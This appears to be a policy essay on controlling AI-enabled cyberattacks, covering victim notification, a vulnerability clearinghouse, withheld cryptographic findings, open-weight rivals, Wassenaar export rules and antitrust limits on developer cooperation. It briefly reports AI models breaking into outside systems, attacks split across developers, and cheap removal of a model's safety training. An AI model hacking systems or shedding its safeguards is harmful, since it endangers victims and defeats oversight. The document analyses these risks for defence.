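Even perfect records on each host would not reveal an attack split between developers, like the one by Calder's dishonest tester. Calder could attach a random job number to every request, and a developer that suspected misuse could ask the others what they had seen under that number. This would link the two halves of the attack without a permanent shared log. Calder would have to issue the numbers and keep the key, because the tester could otherwise invent a different number for each developer. The method would not help if Calder's owner were the attacker, and it would also let investigators follow an honest firm's work across companies.

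### Notice of incidents and flaws

When a model breaks into an outside system, the model's developer may be the only one who knows. The developer should notify the victim directly and include the times, network addresses, stolen logins and commands that the victim's staff need to stop the intrusion. A government agency needs less detail about each victim but should be able to see patterns across incidents. The model's host and any rival provider whose service the attacker also used may need a warning too.

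Existing duties mostly don't require developers to notify victims. The accord covers unintended hacking, but its four layers lead to auditors and directors within the company's own system of oversight. The Forum passes warnings between developers, and Anthropic's promises after the June order concern the US government. The EU's AI Act is legally stronger because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This still doesn't guarantee that the developer will tell a victim.

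A legal deadline for notification, such as 24 hours, would start when the developer notices a problem. It would have helped Hugging Face little, since Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did. A duty to notify is therefore of little use without good monitoring. Short deadlines also produce wrong and incomplete notices, and a small company that receives a false alarm may shut down its service unnecessarily. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a developer's lawyers will want to read any admission before it goes out. A rule that courts can't treat a prompt warning as an admission of fault would reduce the incentive to delay, while leaving the developer liable for the intrusion itself.

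The June order's clearinghouse is for an earlier stage, when someone has found a flaw but nobody is known to have attacked it. Pesoli and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of checking such reports:

checking cost = number of candidates × hours per candidate × hourly wage

Suppose three developers each find 10,000 candidate flaws in the same open-source programs, and checking each candidate takes two hours at $100 an hour. If they work separately, they spend $6 million in total. If 4,000 candidates appear on all three lists and the rest appear on only one, the combined list has 4,000 + 3 × 6,000 = 22,000 entries, and checking it costs $4.4 million. A clearinghouse that matches the lists first would save $1.6 million, less the cost of matching, and would spare maintainers two extra reports of each shared flaw.

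Every real flaw still needs a patch from the software's maintainers. The clearinghouse can decide which patches matter most, but the order gives it no money of its own to pay for them.

Pooling reports of unpatched flaws also creates a target for theft. In 2017, criminals and foreign states attacked computers around the world with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit stolen from the NSA. The NSA, which is helping to set up the clearinghouse, also uses undisclosed flaws to spy. The June order contains no promise that the government will use reports to the clearinghouse only for repair. Without that promise, a European software maker would have good reason to report flaws elsewhere.

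### Restricting a finding instead of a model

Access limits usually control who may use a model, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide who could know what their models had already found. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

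A finding is harder to control than a model. If Anthropic closes a thief's account, the thief can't use Claude against the next shop. But the discovery that changing 1042 to 1043 on the web shop's order page reveals a stranger's address is short enough to send in a text message. Once it spreads, no developer can withdraw it, and the thief no longer needs a model. A finding applies to only one kind of flaw, though, and becomes useless when the shop fixes the page, while a model can go on to find other flaws.

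A weakness in cryptography is an awkward case because it takes so long to repair. The shop's programmer can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every browser, server, bank card and door lock that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Most organisations have fewer engineers and may need longer.

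The companies therefore told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings inside their own organisations, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, perhaps because both would help a rival estimate how hard the work is. They are also adding safeguards so that their public and internal models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Only these safeguards are an access limit of the usual kind, and they are needed because a customer with a similar model might otherwise ask it to repeat the discovery.

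Both companies disclose some of what their models find in this field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. No system in use was at risk. Anthropic also published results in November about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Researchers seem to publish when nobody depends on the broken method and hold back when many people do.

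*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story based on unnamed sources. According to that story, the NSA asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei separately reports that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear was that China could steal the work. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

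The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement announces no pause and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued the day before that slowing legitimate research doesn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust cryptographic methods because experts have spent decades openly trying to break them, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that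 sells encryption products, but most cryptographers have long held the same view of open testing.

The facts of this case support her main point. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could probably do so too, and without the research the government would have had no reason to hurry the switch. The argument is weaker for turning a weakness into a complete attack. Once defenders know that a method is unsafe, a complete attack adds less to their knowledge and creates something worth stealing. They may still need to know how much computing power an attack would take so they can set deadlines, but a small team could work that out without building the attack. If the reports are accurate, the NSA may have wanted something like this.

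The statement also shows that two companies can supply only a small part of a shared control. Both restricted their findings and are adding safeguards, but no one outside the United States signed, and neither did Google, which VandeHei says had also reported progress to the government.

### Developers who stay outside

Open-weight developers have been matching restricted American models within months, so members of a shared system would need a plan for rivals that never join. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The developers among them seemed to expect rivals to catch up.

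Pressure on developers who don't join the shared controls would have limited effect. Large hosts could refuse to offer a model that hasn't been through the common test, and governments could refuse to buy it. This might persuade a company that wants American or European customers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading published weights. Toh and Jain propose keeping the most capable models from being downloadable at all, but a regulator can enforce that only against developers in its jurisdiction. They also warn that testing the published model reveals little about altered copies. Researchers have removed the safety training from one large open model, Llama 2, for under $200.

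Members could do more with the notice they get before a model's weights come out. Moonshot left 12 days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and its deadline for publishing the weights. In that time, government testers could run the common test on the hosted version and report which restricted abilities it has. Members could use the model to look for flaws in widely used software, and the clearinghouse could handle those flaws first. Once the weights were out, members would loosen their limits on the reported abilities for verified defenders, who would otherwise have weaker tools than attackers.

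The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 during such an interval in July, so part of this plan is already possible. But twelve days is too short to patch much, and the plan works only if the outside developer announces a date and offers a hosted version first.

Treating every outsider as a threat would hurt any university group or start-up that stays outside because it can't afford the audits. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few leading providers for price, access and independence. A club of large developers that could shut out competitors would increase that dependence. Membership should be cheap for small developers, and the test should apply only to models near the threshold.

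### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

Governments have tried once before to agree on limits for hacking tools, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The group had 41 members in 2013. It includes the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. Each member puts the group's control lists into its own national law, since the lists are not binding in themselves.

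In December 2013 the members added controls connected with "intrusion software". They were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems for producing and operating intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

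A working exploit often fits that definition. If a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American browser and explains to the maker how to get past the browser's protections, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it abroad could need an export licence. A call between colleagues in two countries during an attack could need one too. Because the wording described what the software does, it could cover defenders' exploits as well as attackers'.

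The trouble became obvious when governments began to apply the text. The US Commerce Department proposed a strict version in May 2015, and security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the US went back to the other members to ask for changes. That same year HP, which then ran the Zero Day Initiative, withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal risk of moving exploits across borders, even though the contest was meant to get flaws to the phone makers.

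In December 2017 the members exempted two activities from the controls on technology. One was vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The other was sharing information needed to respond to an attack. The members also narrowed the wording for software that operates intrusion tools. The American rules took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

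The revision worked better because it considered who receives the information and for what purpose. Any agreement on AI models would need similar exemptions from the start, so that a model may explain a flaw to the person who has to repair it, including a foreigner. The June export order had no such exemption. Forty-one governments needed four years to correct the text they had agreed on, while the protected period for a leading model now lasts months. An international agreement could therefore settle the lasting points, such as protection for defenders, and leave the list of restricted abilities to a technical body that can change it quickly.

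### Permission to cooperate

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or jointly withholding products, and an agreement to refuse the same customer can be an illegal boycott. Several of the controls above come close to breaking these rules.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not need to wait for one. The subscribers may well lose, because publicly supporting a slowdown is very different from secretly agreeing to delay products. But the case still gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep engineers out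 of safety talks with competitors.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good precedent dates from 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices and business plans. Guidance is quicker to write than a law and easier to withdraw if companies abuse it.

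It would probably be enough for sharing jailbreaks, warning victims and running a common test. For expulsions, regulators could approve a design in which an independent body passes the evidence to developers and each decides alone whether to act. An honest firm that lost access could then challenge the developer's decision, and competing developers would have no agreement to shut it out.

Guidance shows companies what regulators will tolerate, but it doesn't bind courts, and private customers filed the September suit. The president's signature on the accord also doesn't make an otherwise illegal agreement between its members lawful. Congress would need to act to give companies legal certainty.

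The risk is greatest for an agreement to wait before releasing a model. Each laboratory has more reason to wait if it can rely on the others to wait too, but a promise between rivals to keep products off the market is close to what the subscribers allege. An exemption for such promises would also let large developers protect their sales by calling a delay a safety measure. If a delay is worth having, a legislature could set its length and conditions for every developer, so that none would need a promise from its competitors.
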